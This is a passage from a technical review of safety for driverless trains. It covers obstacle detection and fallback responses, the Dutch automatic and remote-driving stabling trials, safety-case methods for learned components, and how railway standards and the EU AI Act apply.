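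The study shows that a verified controller can guarantee little when its inputs come from an imperfect detector. The percentages are not estimates of accident rates in a real yard, because signals in the simulation could change unusually often and the model placed every detected signal at the same distance from the train.

### When the picture is wrong

The guarantees differ mainly in what they assume about perception:

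| Work | What it guarantees or aims to ensure | What it assumes about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | The train never passes the end of its movement authority | Does not use perception of obstacles; needs correct data on the train, the line and the authority |
| Zhao | The train stays below the speed limit; shown in simulation | Does not use perception of obstacles; needs correct location and speed |
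| Sophia University | The filter enforces speed limits and keeps braking possible; tested in simulation | Covers speed control only |
| Gruteser and colleagues | The controller obeys signals | Perfect perception; the shield catches some missed signals |

A designer could extend the check by Kabra and colleagues to obstacles by treating the nearest one as the end of the route. If *o* is its position, the train may drive freely only if

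min(*e*, *o*) − *p* > stopping distance.

This works even if the detector is slightly wrong. If it can misplace an obstacle by up to 10 metres, the checker subtracts 10 metres from *o* and the train still stops in time. But if the detector misses a person altogether, the checker has no value for *o* and uses *e* alone. The train then hits the person, even though the checker correctly calculated that it could stop before the end of its route.

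The shield in the shunting yard could catch some missed signals because the map showed where to expect them. The same check can't catch a missed obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a child crossing the track, because no map can show where one will appear.

The alternative is to require confirmation that the track is clear, like the certificate suggested in the previous section. The checker would then replace *e* with the end of the confirmed stretch whenever that is closer. With a delay of one second and braking at 1 m/s², the permitted speed would be about 33 km/h for 50 metres of confirmed track, 68 km/h for 200 metres and 98 km/h for 400 metres. A learned component could still choose any speed below the limit, even if it drove badly. The remaining danger is that the sensors report a stretch of track as clear when somebody is on it, and no check on the driving decision can correct that error.

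## What does the train do when perception or control fails?

When a driverless train's perception becomes unreliable or its driving software fails, the train normally brakes to a standstill. A stationary train cannot hit anyone, the signalling keeps other trains away from it, and the brakes apply automatically if they lose air pressure or the control signal. Engineers call this condition a safe state. They design the train to enter it after most serious faults, but in some places stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

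### When stopping is not safe

A fire in a tunnel is the best-known exception. The train can run on to the next station or stop at once so that passengers can walk out. *Adaptable Safety Concepts for Underground Rail, Transit, and Roadway Applications* (Hagenah and Pospisil, 2025) describes this decision as fundamental to a safe outcome and notes that traditional rules may not specify how a driverless train should make it. Because a GoA4 train has no driver to decide on the spot, designers have to settle the response in advance. The system must then report the fire, start the right ventilation, adjust how other trains run and guide passengers out, all without human intervention.

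Suppose a burning train is 4 kilometres from the end of a tunnel. It needs 2.4 minutes to get out at 100 km/h, 6 minutes at 40 km/h and 48 minutes at a walking pace of 5 km/h. If its perception also fails, crawling is probably the wrong response, although it would be right on open track. People and fallen trees seldom get into a tunnel, and ETCS still keeps the train clear of other trains.

A long viaduct may have no walkway, so passengers on a train stopped there cannot get off and rescuers cannot easily reach them. Even on ordinary track, a stopped train is safe only for a limited time. If the air conditioning fails on a hot day and nobody explains the delay, passengers may force the doors and climb down onto a line where other trains are running or a conductor rail is live. The control centre then has to find out in time to stop traffic on the neighbouring track. Foreste and colleagues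 list emergency handling and communication with passengers among the processes that R2DATO still has to clarify, especially for fully automatic trains.

Designers could mark tunnels and bridges on the digital map as places where the train should avoid stopping. After a fault that leaves enough of the system working, such as the loss of one camera, the train would continue slowly to the next suitable stopping place. It would still have to brake immediately for an obstacle in its path, even in a tunnel or on a bridge.

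### Responses short of a full stop

Most faults leave the train partly able to see and drive, so it has several options besides continuing normally and making an emergency stop. The examples below are illustrative.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Warn with the horn or alert the control centre | Somebody is near the track, or one of several sensors has failed | A fallen tree does not react to a horn |
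| Slow down | The sensors work, but at shorter range | The train must know how much range is left |
| Stop | An obstacle is in the path, or no sensor is reliable | The train may stop in a bad place |
| Wait for remote help | The train is stationary and has a radio connection | The operator may be busy and relies on camera pictures |
| Continue at walking pace | An operator or a short-range sensor can check the next few metres | A station 3 kilometres away is 36 minutes away |
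| Send staff | The connection is lost, equipment is broken or passengers need help | Staff may take an hour to arrive |

The train also needs a rule for returning to normal. A detector may report a person in one image and not in the next, and a train that reacted to every change would keep braking and accelerating. Keeping the restriction for a few seconds after the last report prevents this and adds little delay.

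### How loss of range becomes a speed limit

A train can stop for a stationary obstacle only if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance at which it reliably detects the obstacle. Without any reaction time, the stopping distance is

*v*² ÷ 2*a*,

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. With a cautious deceleration of 0.7 m/s², instead of the 1 m/s² used so far, a train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) needs about 1,410 metres, and a train at 40 km/h needs about 88 metres. Turning the formula round gives the highest speed for a given range:

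*v* = √(2 × 0.7 × range).

| Reliable sensor range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1,410 metres | 160 km/h |
| 300 metres | 74 km/h |
| 150 metres | 52 km/h |
| 88 metres | 40 km/h |
| 50 metres | 30 km/h |
| 22 metres | 20 km/h |

Losing half the range lowers the permitted speed by about 30%, and losing three quarters halves it. Any reaction time lowers these speeds further.

The limit can change while the train is moving. Suppose fog cuts the sensor range from 300 to 150 metres when the train is running at 74 km/h. The train needs 150 metres to slow to 52 km/h, and until then it cannot stop within its new sensor range. If it brakes immediately, it can still stop within the 300 metres its sensors covered before the fog. The sensors would already have detected a tree lying there, but a person could have stepped onto the track since.

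Railways do not normally hold drivers to such a limit on a line that the signalling has cleared. In the German field experiments described earlier, people detected a person in ordinary clothing at 240 metres by day, and at that range the limit would be only 66 km/h. Supporters of driverless trains could reasonably object to making a machine with the same range run more slowly than a driver. One reason to do so is that the machine has not yet been shown to detect obstacles as reliably as a driver within that range. An operator might apply the limit strictly in yards, in stations and at level crossings, where people are most likely to be on the track, and accept higher speeds elsewhere if the safety case supports them.

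Stopping distance is also why trials begin at low speed. At 20 km/h, existing sensors reach well beyond the stopping distance, and a safety driver has time to correct a mistake. AutomatedTrain's demonstration ran at up to 40 km/h for the same reason.

### The Dutch stabling trial

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial that shows how these limits apply to a real train. The operator NS and the manufacturer CAF refitted a regional train, the Sprinter New Generation, to drive itself between stations and the yards where trains park between services. From June to September 2025, it ran without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede, on 8 kilometres of double track shared with normal traffic. A safety driver, a test supervisor and a test leader were on board, and in some of the tests a remote operator in Utrecht, 116 kilometres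 away, could take over.

No Dutch yard has ETCS, so CAF added adapters that let the automatic system work with the older national train protection. The train also had to read lineside signals with its cameras.

The train carried a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two lenses, and a box with a lidar and short-range, long-range and thermal cameras. The team used both when the train was stationary, but used only the stereo camera to detect obstacles in the moving tests. The team was concerned about the reliability of the lidar box and did not want less tested software to distract from the rest of the trial. The moving train therefore had only one detection channel, based on a neural network, and none of the redundancy discussed earlier.

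The collision avoidance system works as follows:

1. **Find objects.** The network looks for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. Tracking software follows each one over successive images and removes some errors.
2. **Locate them.** The stereo images give the distance, and a second network estimates where the track runs up to the first switch.
3. **Assess the danger.** The APM checks whether an object is on the track, within 0.5 metres of it or within 1.5 metres.
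4. **Set a limit.** An object in either of the two inner zones becomes the end of the train's permitted route, as if there were a red signal in front of it. An object in the outer zone produces a temporary speed restriction.
5. **Brake.** The ATO calculates a braking curve for these limits. If an obstacle is less than 15 metres away, the APM requests full service braking, the strongest level below emergency braking.

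This is the extended check from the previous section, so it sets no limit when the network misses an obstacle. The network had no category for fallen trees or rocks, which are among the large obstacles that safe.trAIn wanted a train to detect.

If the APM loses its connection to perception or to the positioning system, the train makes an emergency stop. If perception is connected but reports a fault, the train applies full service braking and remains stopped until the fault clears. Perception reports a fault after one 100-millisecond processing cycle without new data, so a brief interruption in one camera's data could stop the train.

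The train completed 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. The first week went badly because several systems had to work together for the first time and maintenance work had changed the track layout. The safety driver had to intervene when the train approached obstacles, lost its position or failed to restart after an intermediate station, and when other trains disrupted the timetable. Braakman and colleagues do not report the number of interventions. By the second and final week the software was fairly stable, and the train ran automatically for a full day.

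The obstacle tests were much narrower. The team placed a mannequin on the track in Enschede yard, in daylight and dry weather, and the train approached at 20 km/h. It also drove towards buffer stops and other trains. After the team fixed the early faults, the train always stopped at least 15 metres away, and the team recorded no missed obstacles. The system raised some false alarms for people standing safely behind the platform line and, in curves, for trains on the neighbouring track.

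The absence of misses is encouraging but weak evidence. Braakman and colleagues mention at least ten runs with mannequins. Ten independent encounters without a miss would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 26%. The runs were also very similar, and the mannequin wore an adult's reflective vest. That makes the test suitable for a shunting yard, where workers wear such vests, but we can infer little from it about how well the system would detect a child or a person in a dark coat.

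In the stationary tests, the detection ranges were short:

| Object | Stereo camera | Lidar box |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 metres | 70 metres |
| Another train | 70 metres | 90 metres |
| Buffer stop | 70 metres | 90 metres |

The long-range camera could recognise objects further away, but beyond 90 metres too few lidar points hit them to establish their position.

Braakman and colleagues calculate that a range of 50 metres supports speeds of up to 34 km/h, assuming one second of delay and the train's maximum deceleration of 1.1 m/s². But at that speed, the train would stop right at the obstacle. Subtracting the system's own 15-metre margin leaves 35 metres for stopping, which lowers the maximum speed to about 28 km/h.

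On the main line the train ran far faster than that. The trial report gives the train's top speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in others. Even from 80 km/h the train needs 247 metres to stop, so if it detected a person 50 metres ahead, it would still hit them at about 75 km/h. Between stations, safety depended almost entirely on the safety driver and on nobody being on the track. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h for the rest of the route and adding detectors beside the track at level crossings and curves.

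The paper on the automatic stabling trial concludes that automatic stabling is technically feasible under "happy flow" conditions, with safety drivers and technicians on board. It does not consider the train a complete or deployable GoA4 system, because the train could not prepare itself for service and the trial excluded night running, severe weather and deliberate failures. The trial tested part of the fallback. A remote driver stopped the train, took control and drove on. A remote driver also took control and drove on after a fault had stopped the train.

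### What a remote driver can and cannot do

Remote driving could serve as a fallback, since it puts a person back in charge without putting one on every train. The same Dutch team tested it separately in 92 runs on the same line, covering about 750 kilometres. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers quickly learned to accelerate, brake and follow signals from a desk in Utrecht.

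The delay between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen was usually 150 to 200 milliseconds. At 125 km/h, the train travels up to 7 metres in that time, and 42 metres during occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds. Such delays make little difference in a yard, but at line speed they reduce the distance left for braking.

If the remote-driving connection failed for two seconds, the train applied full service braking. At 125 km/h, it would travel 69 metres before the brakes received a command. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but make the train stop for more brief interruptions. During one weekend of testing, the connection failed repeatedly at the same spot near Enschede station. The team eventually found that a festival with 17,500 visitors was using the same mobile network. Losing the fallback when crowds gather is a particular problem for a passenger railway.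 Braakman and colleagues recommend reserving network capacity for remote driving.

A private network can support remote driving inside a depot. On 29 January 2026, Deutsche Bahn and Alstom drove a Munich S-Bahn train remotely over Deutsche Bahn's own local 5G network. According to Alstom (2026), a gateway connects the controls of older trains to a standard remote desk, and extra cameras and sensors show the operator what is around the train. Railway Gazette reports that the depot handles about 350 shunting movements a day and that Deutsche Bahn spent €1 million on the equipment. Alstom describes the test as a step towards a possible prototype and publishes no measurements of delay or driving errors. The test shows that remote driving can be fitted to an existing train within months, but not how safely it would work outside the depot.

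Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, propose automatic emergency braking whenever a moving train loses its connection, and argue that no driver then needs to be on board to handle that failure. This works on open track, but tunnels are among the places where a train is most likely to lose its radio connection and where an unplanned stop can be most dangerous. A better rule would depend on the train's location and let the automatic system drive on to a safer place if it still could.

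### Driving without feeling the train

*Perceived risks and benefits of automation in heavy rail*, by Schnücker, Quante and Voß, reports on three workshops with a total of six train drivers and two train attendants. The drivers were concerned that remote operators would lack sensory feedback from the train and its surroundings. The Dutch results support this concern. Several remote drivers reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and explained that they could not feel the speed as they would in a cab. The only sound from the train came through an open video call.

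Distances were also hard to judge. Some trains stopped more than 20 metres from the sign at Enschede Kennispark station. The average stopping position was only 0.3 metres from the sign because stops before and after it cancelled out. The cameras did not show the area to the front right of the train, so the sign disappeared from view when the driver needed it.

In the most serious incident, a remote driver had completed several runs and had just been complimented on his progress. The train left ten minutes early and met an unusual yellow signal, which he did not consciously notice. He could not tell on the screen whether the next signal was yellow or red, decided it was yellow and told the staff on board. It was red, and the safety driver braked and stopped the train before it. In a second case, the safety driver intervened because a remote driver had not recognised a flashing yellow signal.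 The Dutch report describes both interventions in its results but mentions only one in its summary.

Braakman and colleagues attribute the red-signal incident to tiredness, expectation, unfamiliar equipment and difficulty telling the colours apart. Better cameras may help with the colours. The fast cameras in the trial reproduced red and yellow poorly, and in some light they made steady signals appear to flicker. Four of the seven remote drivers who answered the relevant questions reported greater physical effort, and two had symptoms suggesting mild motion sickness.

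These drivers were at the controls from the start of each run. An operator who takes over a stranded train has a harder job, because he must first find out where it is, why it stopped and what is around it. He may also not see much more than the automatic system could. Fog affects his cameras too, even if they are separate from those used for obstacle detection. Remote driving helps most when the automatic system has stopped for something it cannot interpret but a person can, such as a plastic sheet on the rails.

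### How many trains, and who is responsible?

Funke and colleagues let one supervisor watch several automatic trains, but they assign each train that needs remote driving its own driver. They do not set a maximum number of trains per supervisor.

A simple illustration shows what such a number depends on. Suppose one person looks after ten trains, each of which needs help once in 20 hours for 15 minutes. When one train calls for help, the chance that the person is already busy with one of the other nine is about

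9 × 0.25 ÷ 20 ≈ 11%.

This assumes that the calls are independent, but a storm or a network fault can stop all ten trains at once, and the last might wait more than two hours. The operator therefore has to plan staffing for such events and decide which trains to help first, considering whether they are in tunnels or full of passengers.

Funke and colleagues also say that someone able to act must always answer the signaller's calls to the train and emergency alerts sent to every train in an area, and that the remote driver must be able to reach the signaller, any attendant on board and the passengers. In the Dutch trial, safety calls did not reach the remote desk, which was one reason the train still needed a driver on board. Funke and colleagues add that the railway company must adapt the driver's job description and its own organisation, and that current operating rules assume a driver on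 the train.

Making the supervisor responsible for obstacles in front of a moving train would be unfair and unsafe. At 80 km/h, an obstacle that becomes visible at 50 metres leaves just over two seconds to react, even if the supervisor is looking at the right screen. The safety case can more plausibly rely on a remote operator for decisions about a stationary train, such as whether to move it, warn passengers or send help. An operator who starts driving the train can be responsible for obeying signals and speed limits only if the pictures are good enough to read them.

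AI can help a remote operator watch for obstacles. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Konsortium entwickelt sichere Fernsteuerung mit KI-basierter Hinderniserkennung für den Betrieb im Bahndepot* (2025) announces RemODtrAIn, a project in which a person drives trains remotely in a depot with support from AI-based obstacle detection. The operator and the AI can then each catch obstacles the other misses, provided that the operator does not start to rely on the AI and stop looking.

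The R2DATO safety analysis of the driving modules leaves remote driving to a separate work package (8.4). The integrity levels that Foreste and colleagues calculated therefore do not cover a failed video link or a remote driver's mistake.

Some failures still need staff on site. During an uncoupling test in the Netherlands, the safety driver had to fix a mechanical fault by hand, and a dirty camera lens needs an automatic cleaner or a person to wipe it. Passengers may need help too. In a survey of 942 people, Schnücker and colleagues found that passengers with reduced mobility had the greatest demand for staff on automated trains. These passengers would also find it hardest to climb down from a stranded train.

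### The harm done by needless braking

Designers can't make the train brake at the slightest doubt, because stopping disrupts operations and can injure passengers. Braakman and colleagues class a false alarm from the detector as a medium problem, because it disrupts operations but hurts nobody. That is reasonable for an empty train on its way to a yard, but on a busy regional train, people stand in the aisles, carry hot drinks and walk to the toilet. Braking at 1 m/s² affects a standing passenger about as much as if the floor suddenly tilted by 6°, and some people will fall.

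False alarms also cause delays. A train that makes an emergency stop from 100 km/h, waits two minutes while an operator checks the track, and then accelerates at 0.5 m/s² loses about 2.7 minutes. With one false alarm per 100 hours, the fleet in the earlier example would stop needlessly 2,000 times a year and lose about 90 hours, not counting delays to the trains behind.

Frequent false alarms may also make operators less careful. If a train meets one real obstacle every 10,000 hours and raises one false alarm every 100 hours, an operator will clear about 100 false alarms for every real obstacle. After enough of them, he may assume that a real obstacle is another false alarm and release the train without looking carefully.

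Gentler braking reduces the risk of falls. The Dutch system can lower the speed limit step by step instead of braking hard, which works when an object is beside the track or still far away. This helps less when the detector first picks up a person at 50 metres, because the train may need all its braking power. A longer sensor range therefore makes false alarms less harmful and gives the train more time to stop for real obstacles.

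## How is the safety of such a train argued and approved?

Before a driverless train can carry passengers, its developers have to show that its detectors, monitors and fallbacks together make it safe enough. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. EN 50129 sets out the form of a safety case for conventional railway electronics. The safe.trAIn partners kept that form and added evidence about machine learning.

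### The five-part argument

Meller and colleagues rest the safety case on five pillars:

1. Development processes tailored to perception, which start from the operational design domain (ODD) and deal with the known weaknesses of machine learning at every stage.
2. Dissimilar redundancy, with different sensors, detection methods and processing paths.
3. An understanding of why the system gives its results.
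4. Tests of the components and the whole system, with real and simulated data.
5. Monitoring in operation, to check that the system remains safe after approval.

The third pillar is needed because a detector can identify objects correctly for the wrong reason. It might learn to recognise track workers by their orange vests, do well on test images full of vests, and then miss a child who isn't wearing one. To find such shortcuts, the project used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a result. Engineers compare the highlighted area with the marked outline of the object using intersection over union, the overlap measure described earlier. Meller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to explain the whole system, so they ask only for adequate explanations of individual components.

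They also say that the pillars can offset each other's weaknesses, and that this balance determines how such a system should be validated. They do not say which pillar offsets which weakness, so the pairings below are an interpretation. The last column draws on Röhrig, who reports on TÜV Rheinland's part in the project, and on Zeller and Schnitzer.

| Weakness | What could offset it | State at the end of the project |
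|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot cover every situation | Monitoring in operation | No reliable way shown to recognise situations absent from the training data |
| Nobody can fully explain a neural network | Dissimilar paths, some of them conventional | Considered, but not implemented in concrete form |
| A single detector misses obstacles | Other detectors | Unclear whether the combination performs better than its parts |
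| A good process can still produce a poor detector | Tests | Doubts about how representative and statistically significant they were |

The idea is sound, but it works only if the pillars fail in different places, and the same is true of redundant detectors. Suppose the developers forget to include people lying between the rails in the ODD. That omission weakens three pillars, because the developers then collect no training images of such people, the testers write no scenario with one, and the designers of the monitor don't think of the case either. A conventional lidar detector might still detect the person, if the train has one. safe.trAIn described how the pillars could support each other but did not show that they do.

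### The landscape of AI safety concerns

The process pillar centres on the project's 22 AI safety concerns, underlying AI-specific issues that could make a system less safe. The project called the list and the method for using it the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. Unlike conventional hazard analysis, which starts from what can go wrong on the railway, the list covers problems in machine learning.

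The method has four steps. First, a team of AI, safety and railway experts selects the concerns that apply to the system. They then break each concern down into specific goals, because a concern like "lack of robustness" is too broad to test. For each goal, they write verifiable requirements, each of which must be checkable with a yes or no. Finally, they collect evidence for each requirement at the right stage of development or operation. If a requirement is not met, they correct the problem and check again.

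The table groups all 22 concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Concerns | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | Several kinds of evidence that it is complete and consistent |
| Poorly planned performance requirements, poor documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design | Reviews and documentation |
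| Too little transparency | Development records and a user manual |
| Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, poor division into training and test data | Measures of data quality, some of which experts must interpret |
| Overfitting or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, and tests of robustness and explainability |
| Hardware problems, integration problems | Tests on the train's own hardware and established software practice |
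| Problems with operational data | Trials on test tracks, or "shadow mode" on ordinary trains |
| Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Project could not show that these are controlled |
| Concept drift | Excluded as irrelevant to this use |

Zeller and Schnitzer consider suitable evidence to be available for the remaining 17 concerns. They don't claim the list is complete, and they recommend adding to it when a new application reveals further concerns.

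### Inaccurate labels, worked through

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the project's learned track detector. People or software label every pixel of the detector's training images as track or not track, and the network also learns their labelling mistakes. For example, one person might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track.

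Random mistakes do limited damage, because neural networks can learn well in spite of them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they teach the network a consistent but wrong pattern. The researchers therefore set three goals, which lead to five requirements:

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A labelling process ensures accuracy | The process follows quality guidelines | Documented guidelines |
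| A labelling process ensures accuracy | The people labelling images know the guidelines | Knowledge test |
| Developers have measured the accuracy of the labels and its effect | A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels | Inspection report |
| Developers have measured the accuracy of the labels and its effect | Inaccurate labels change the network's performance by no more than *ε* | Comparison of two networks |
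| Software finds inaccurate labels and somebody resolves them | Staff correct or remove every image that scores below a threshold *v* | Results of the automatic check |

To test the fourth requirement, developers train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with labels they have deliberately made worse. They then test both versions on separate, accurately labelled images. The requirement is met if

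|performance with accurate labels − performance with inaccurate labels| ≤ *ε*.

Suppose the two versions achieve average overlaps of 90% and 87% with the true track. If *ε* is 2 percentage points, the requirement fails, and the developers need stricter labelling. The automatic check in the last row uses confident learning, a method that uses another model's predictions to estimate which labels are probably wrong, so the quality of the check depends on that model.

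The example makes a vague worry about bad data much easier to check, but it also shows how evidence can fail to establish safety. If the guidelines are wrong, an inspector who follows them will approve every wrong label. The overlap score is also a poor guide to safety at long range, because distant track takes up very little of the image. If the track beyond 150 metres accounts for 2% of the track pixels, a network that ignores it can still score 98%.

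The yes-or-no answers depend on values for *x*, *ε* and *v*, which the paper leaves to the experts on each project. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the whole train may be unclear. But without thresholds there is no clear answer. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr* that safe.trAIn had not defined thresholds for its metrics, so it could judge their contribution to the safety case only qualitatively. The project had a 1% target for the whole system but no numerical link between that target and the quality of a label.

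### The gap between synthetic and real images

The project could not show that four concerns were controlled. Controlling three of them (corner cases, uncertainty and data drift) depends largely on the monitors discussed earlier. The fourth is the use of synthetic data. Real images of people and obstacles in front of trains are scarce, so developers simulate them. A network may then perform differently on the real railway because the simulated light, textures or sensor noise are slightly wrong.

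Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks. The first compares the network's performance on real and synthetic images. The second compares how strongly the units inside the network respond to each kind of image (its neural activation patterns). If these patterns differ too much, the network is processing synthetic images differently from real ones, even if its results look similar.

Even a small difference in performance between synthetic and real images can matter a great deal. If a person detector has a recall of 99% on synthetic images and 97% on real ones, it misses people three times as often in the real ones. The comparison also needs real images of the same kinds of scene, but developers simulate those scenes because they have few real images of them. Similar performance on ordinary scenes doesn't prove similar performance on rare ones. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication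 that sufficiently demonstrates control of this concern.

### Specifying where the train may run

The whole safety argument depends on the ODD, which determines which data to collect, what to test and when a monitor should raise an alarm. Fraunhofer initiated and led the work on DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which appeared in May 2025. The specification arranges the railway vocabulary mentioned earlier as a taxonomy and explains how to use an ODD during development.

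Weiß and colleagues distinguish a taxonomy, which classifies conditions that any train might meet, from an ODD description, which sets the limits for a particular service. For example, the taxonomy might list visibility in metres, and the description might require at least 300 metres. Fraunhofer also built software that translates image labels into ODD terms and shows where the labels and the ODD don't match. If the ODD includes snow but no image has a snow label, the developers have to collect more data or exclude snow from the ODD.

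An ODD can legitimately exclude a difficult condition, but doing so can make the train useless. Weiß and colleagues suggest that an ODD might leave out inner-city areas if a model performs poorly there. A regional train can hardly avoid towns, because most of its passengers board there.

Even a modest ODD is too large to test one combination at a time. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each with 299 encounters would require about 306,000 encounters without a miss.

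### The virtual test field and its data

Simulation is the obvious way to increase the number of encounters. safe.trAIn's virtual test field is software that runs the perception system on recorded or synthetic sensor data, calculates the metrics and passes the results to the safety case. It can test single components, several together or the complete system.

The testers developed each scenario in three stages, using a method from the car industry. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a person standing on the track at dusk. A logical scenario gives ranges, perhaps a distance of 50 to 300 metres and a train speed of 20 to 100 km/h. A concrete scenario picks exact values, such as 200 metres and 60 km/h. Varying these values makes it easy to generate thousands of scenarios, but they may all depict dusk in the same unrealistic way.

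The real recordings of dummies on the Berlin-Spandau test line also have a reality gap, because dummies do not look exactly like people. PROWL, the monitor for unknown objects, flagged a person in these recordings as unknown. Weiß and colleagues point out that PROWL's examples of known objects came from real images, which often did not match the dummies. For the same reason, a detector that finds every dummy might do less well with people.

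Public datasets help because outsiders can check results on the same images. Besides OSDaR23, the partners used RailSem19, another public railway dataset, to develop and validate methods. RailGoerl24, recorded at a TÜV SÜD test centre in Görlitz, contains 12,205 camera images taken from a rail vehicle, with 33,556 boxes marking people. It is useful for comparing person detectors, but the images show actors at a single site. The dataset therefore contains far fewer independent encounters than images, and it is not enough on its own to establish a miss rate for a whole network.

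### What the TÜV assessors concluded

The three TÜV companies carried out a trial assessment of the safety concept, without deciding whether to approve a train. Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the validation methods and general approach plausible and understandable, allowing for the prototype's early stage. They also report that the project had validated its technical concepts in realistic test scenarios.

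Röhrig's account is much less favourable. First tests showed that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, and he calls the safety case unconvincing in many respects. His criticisms include:

- **Thresholds.** The reasons for choosing particular acceptance criteria and limits were not convincing.
- **Explanations.** What a saliency map appears to show depends heavily on who is looking at it.
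- **Software tools.** Machine learning relies on tools whose errors can affect the finished product and whose output users cannot fully check. The project did not examine whether these tools were fit for safety work.

The two accounts agree on the method. Röhrig considers the general approach promising but says that developers would need to carry it out more fully and precisely. He suggests that limited resources and data may explain some of the gaps. In Meller and colleagues' summary, "plausible" describes a way of building the argument and is not a judgment of the detector.

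The assessment also exposed a gap in the standard form of a safety case. Under EN 50129, a technical safety report first shows that the system works correctly when nothing is broken, then what happens when something fails. But a neural network can miss a person even when every part is working as designed. The project therefore added a "Section 2½" on the uncertain behaviour of learned components. It covers dangerous errors that testers have found but developers cannot remove, often because retraining the network to correct one error may cause others. Reporting these errors individually is better than hiding them in an average, but the safety case must then show how often they occur and what protects people when they do.

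Assessors of conventional technology mostly check whether the developers followed established rules. With AI, Röhrig expects them to rely more on expert judgement of each application, so the result will depend more on who does the assessment. He sees no simple way to transfer the project's approach to other applications, so each will need its own safety argument for now.

### What the railway standards allow

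Besides EN 50129 and the software standard EN 50716, developers have to follow EN 50126, which describes the life cycle of a railway system, including how to analyse risks and set safety requirements. According to Röhrig, EN 50126, EN 50129 and the common safety method for risk assessment (CSM-RA) apply unchanged to the functions of the whole train, even if some components use AI.

The difficulty lies with EN 50716. According to its Annex C, machine learning is still under development, and there is no generally accepted, proven practice for verifying and validating it. The standard advises against AI at SIL 1 to SIL 4, as described earlier, and Röhrig notes that a learned component also fails to meet many other requirements for development activities and documents.

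He suggests borrowing measures from other publications, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 on autonomous systems, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The developer must still prove that the chosen measures are effective enough for the required SIL. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes how to build an assurance argument, but Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet.

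safe.trAIn produced two railway documents of its own, but neither fills this gap. DIN DKE SPEC 99002, published in March 2025, defines terms for AI in railway applications, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 deals with the ODD. Fraunhofer, DIN and the electrical engineering association VDE also drafted a proposal for a third, on how to choose metrics for safety-critical AI. It might have helped with the missing thresholds, but they dropped it because important partners lacked the resources and other topics took priority.

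### Does the EU AI Act apply to the train?

Meller and colleagues write that the AI Act's requirements for transparency, traceability and risk management must feed directly into the development and approval of such systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, those requirements apply less directly.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Section B of the annex lists Directive (EU) 2016/797, the railway interoperability law under which trains are authorised. A learned obstacle detector whose output can determine whether a train brakes would therefore normally count as high-risk.

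Article 2(2) then makes an exception for products in Section B. Only the classification rule, the articles that amend the sector's own laws and the provision on reviewing the Act apply to them, along with a conditional rule on regulatory sandboxes. The Act therefore does not directly subject the train's manufacturer or operator to the high-risk requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, or to the duties of providers and deployers.

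The AI Act's high-risk requirements are meant to reach trains through railway law. The Act amends Directive 2016/797, as its full title, quoted by Röhrig, shows. Under Article 106, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules under the directive that concern AI safety components. These rules include the technical specifications for interoperability, which set detailed requirements for trains and infrastructure. The wording "take into account" leaves the Commission room to adapt the high-risk requirements to railways.

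Preparing for them is still worthwhile. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the Act's robustness requirement as one reason to test the track detector in poor light and bad weather, and a safety case would need the results of those tests anyway.

### Who is responsible for what

The railway safety directive, (EU) 2016/798, makes train operators and infrastructure managers responsible for the safe operation of their own parts of the railway. Manufacturers must supply equipment that meets the specified requirements and conditions of use. The common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (CSM-RA) also requires an independent assessment of significant changes.

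| Organisation | Main duty | Examples for a driverless train |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Supply a train that is safe under stated conditions | Define the ODD, provide evidence of the miss rate, control software changes |
| Train operator | Control the risks of running its trains | Keep trains within the ODD, clean sensors, train remote staff, report missed obstacles |
| Infrastructure manager | Control the risks of the line | Maintain fences and crossings, cut back trees, provide correct route data |
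| Independent assessor | Examine the risk assessment and its results | Question the thresholds, the independence of detectors and the choice of tests |

Under the CSM-RA, the company proposing the change, not the assessor, remains responsible for the train. The company receives the assessor's report and decides how to act on it. If it disagrees with any part, it must document its reasons. It must also declare in writing that all identified hazards are under control. For a new type of train, ERA or a national safety authority then decides whether to authorise the vehicle.

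Some hazards involve more than one of these organisations. If the infrastructure manager moves a track during building work and the train's digital map still shows the old position, the train may detect a person correctly but place them on the wrong track. The manufacturer should have stated in the safety case that the train depends on an up-to-date map. The infrastructure manager has to pass on the change, and the operator must not run the train there until the new map is on board. Unless they agree who checks the map before the first train in the morning, each may assume that another has done it.

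### Retraining an approved network

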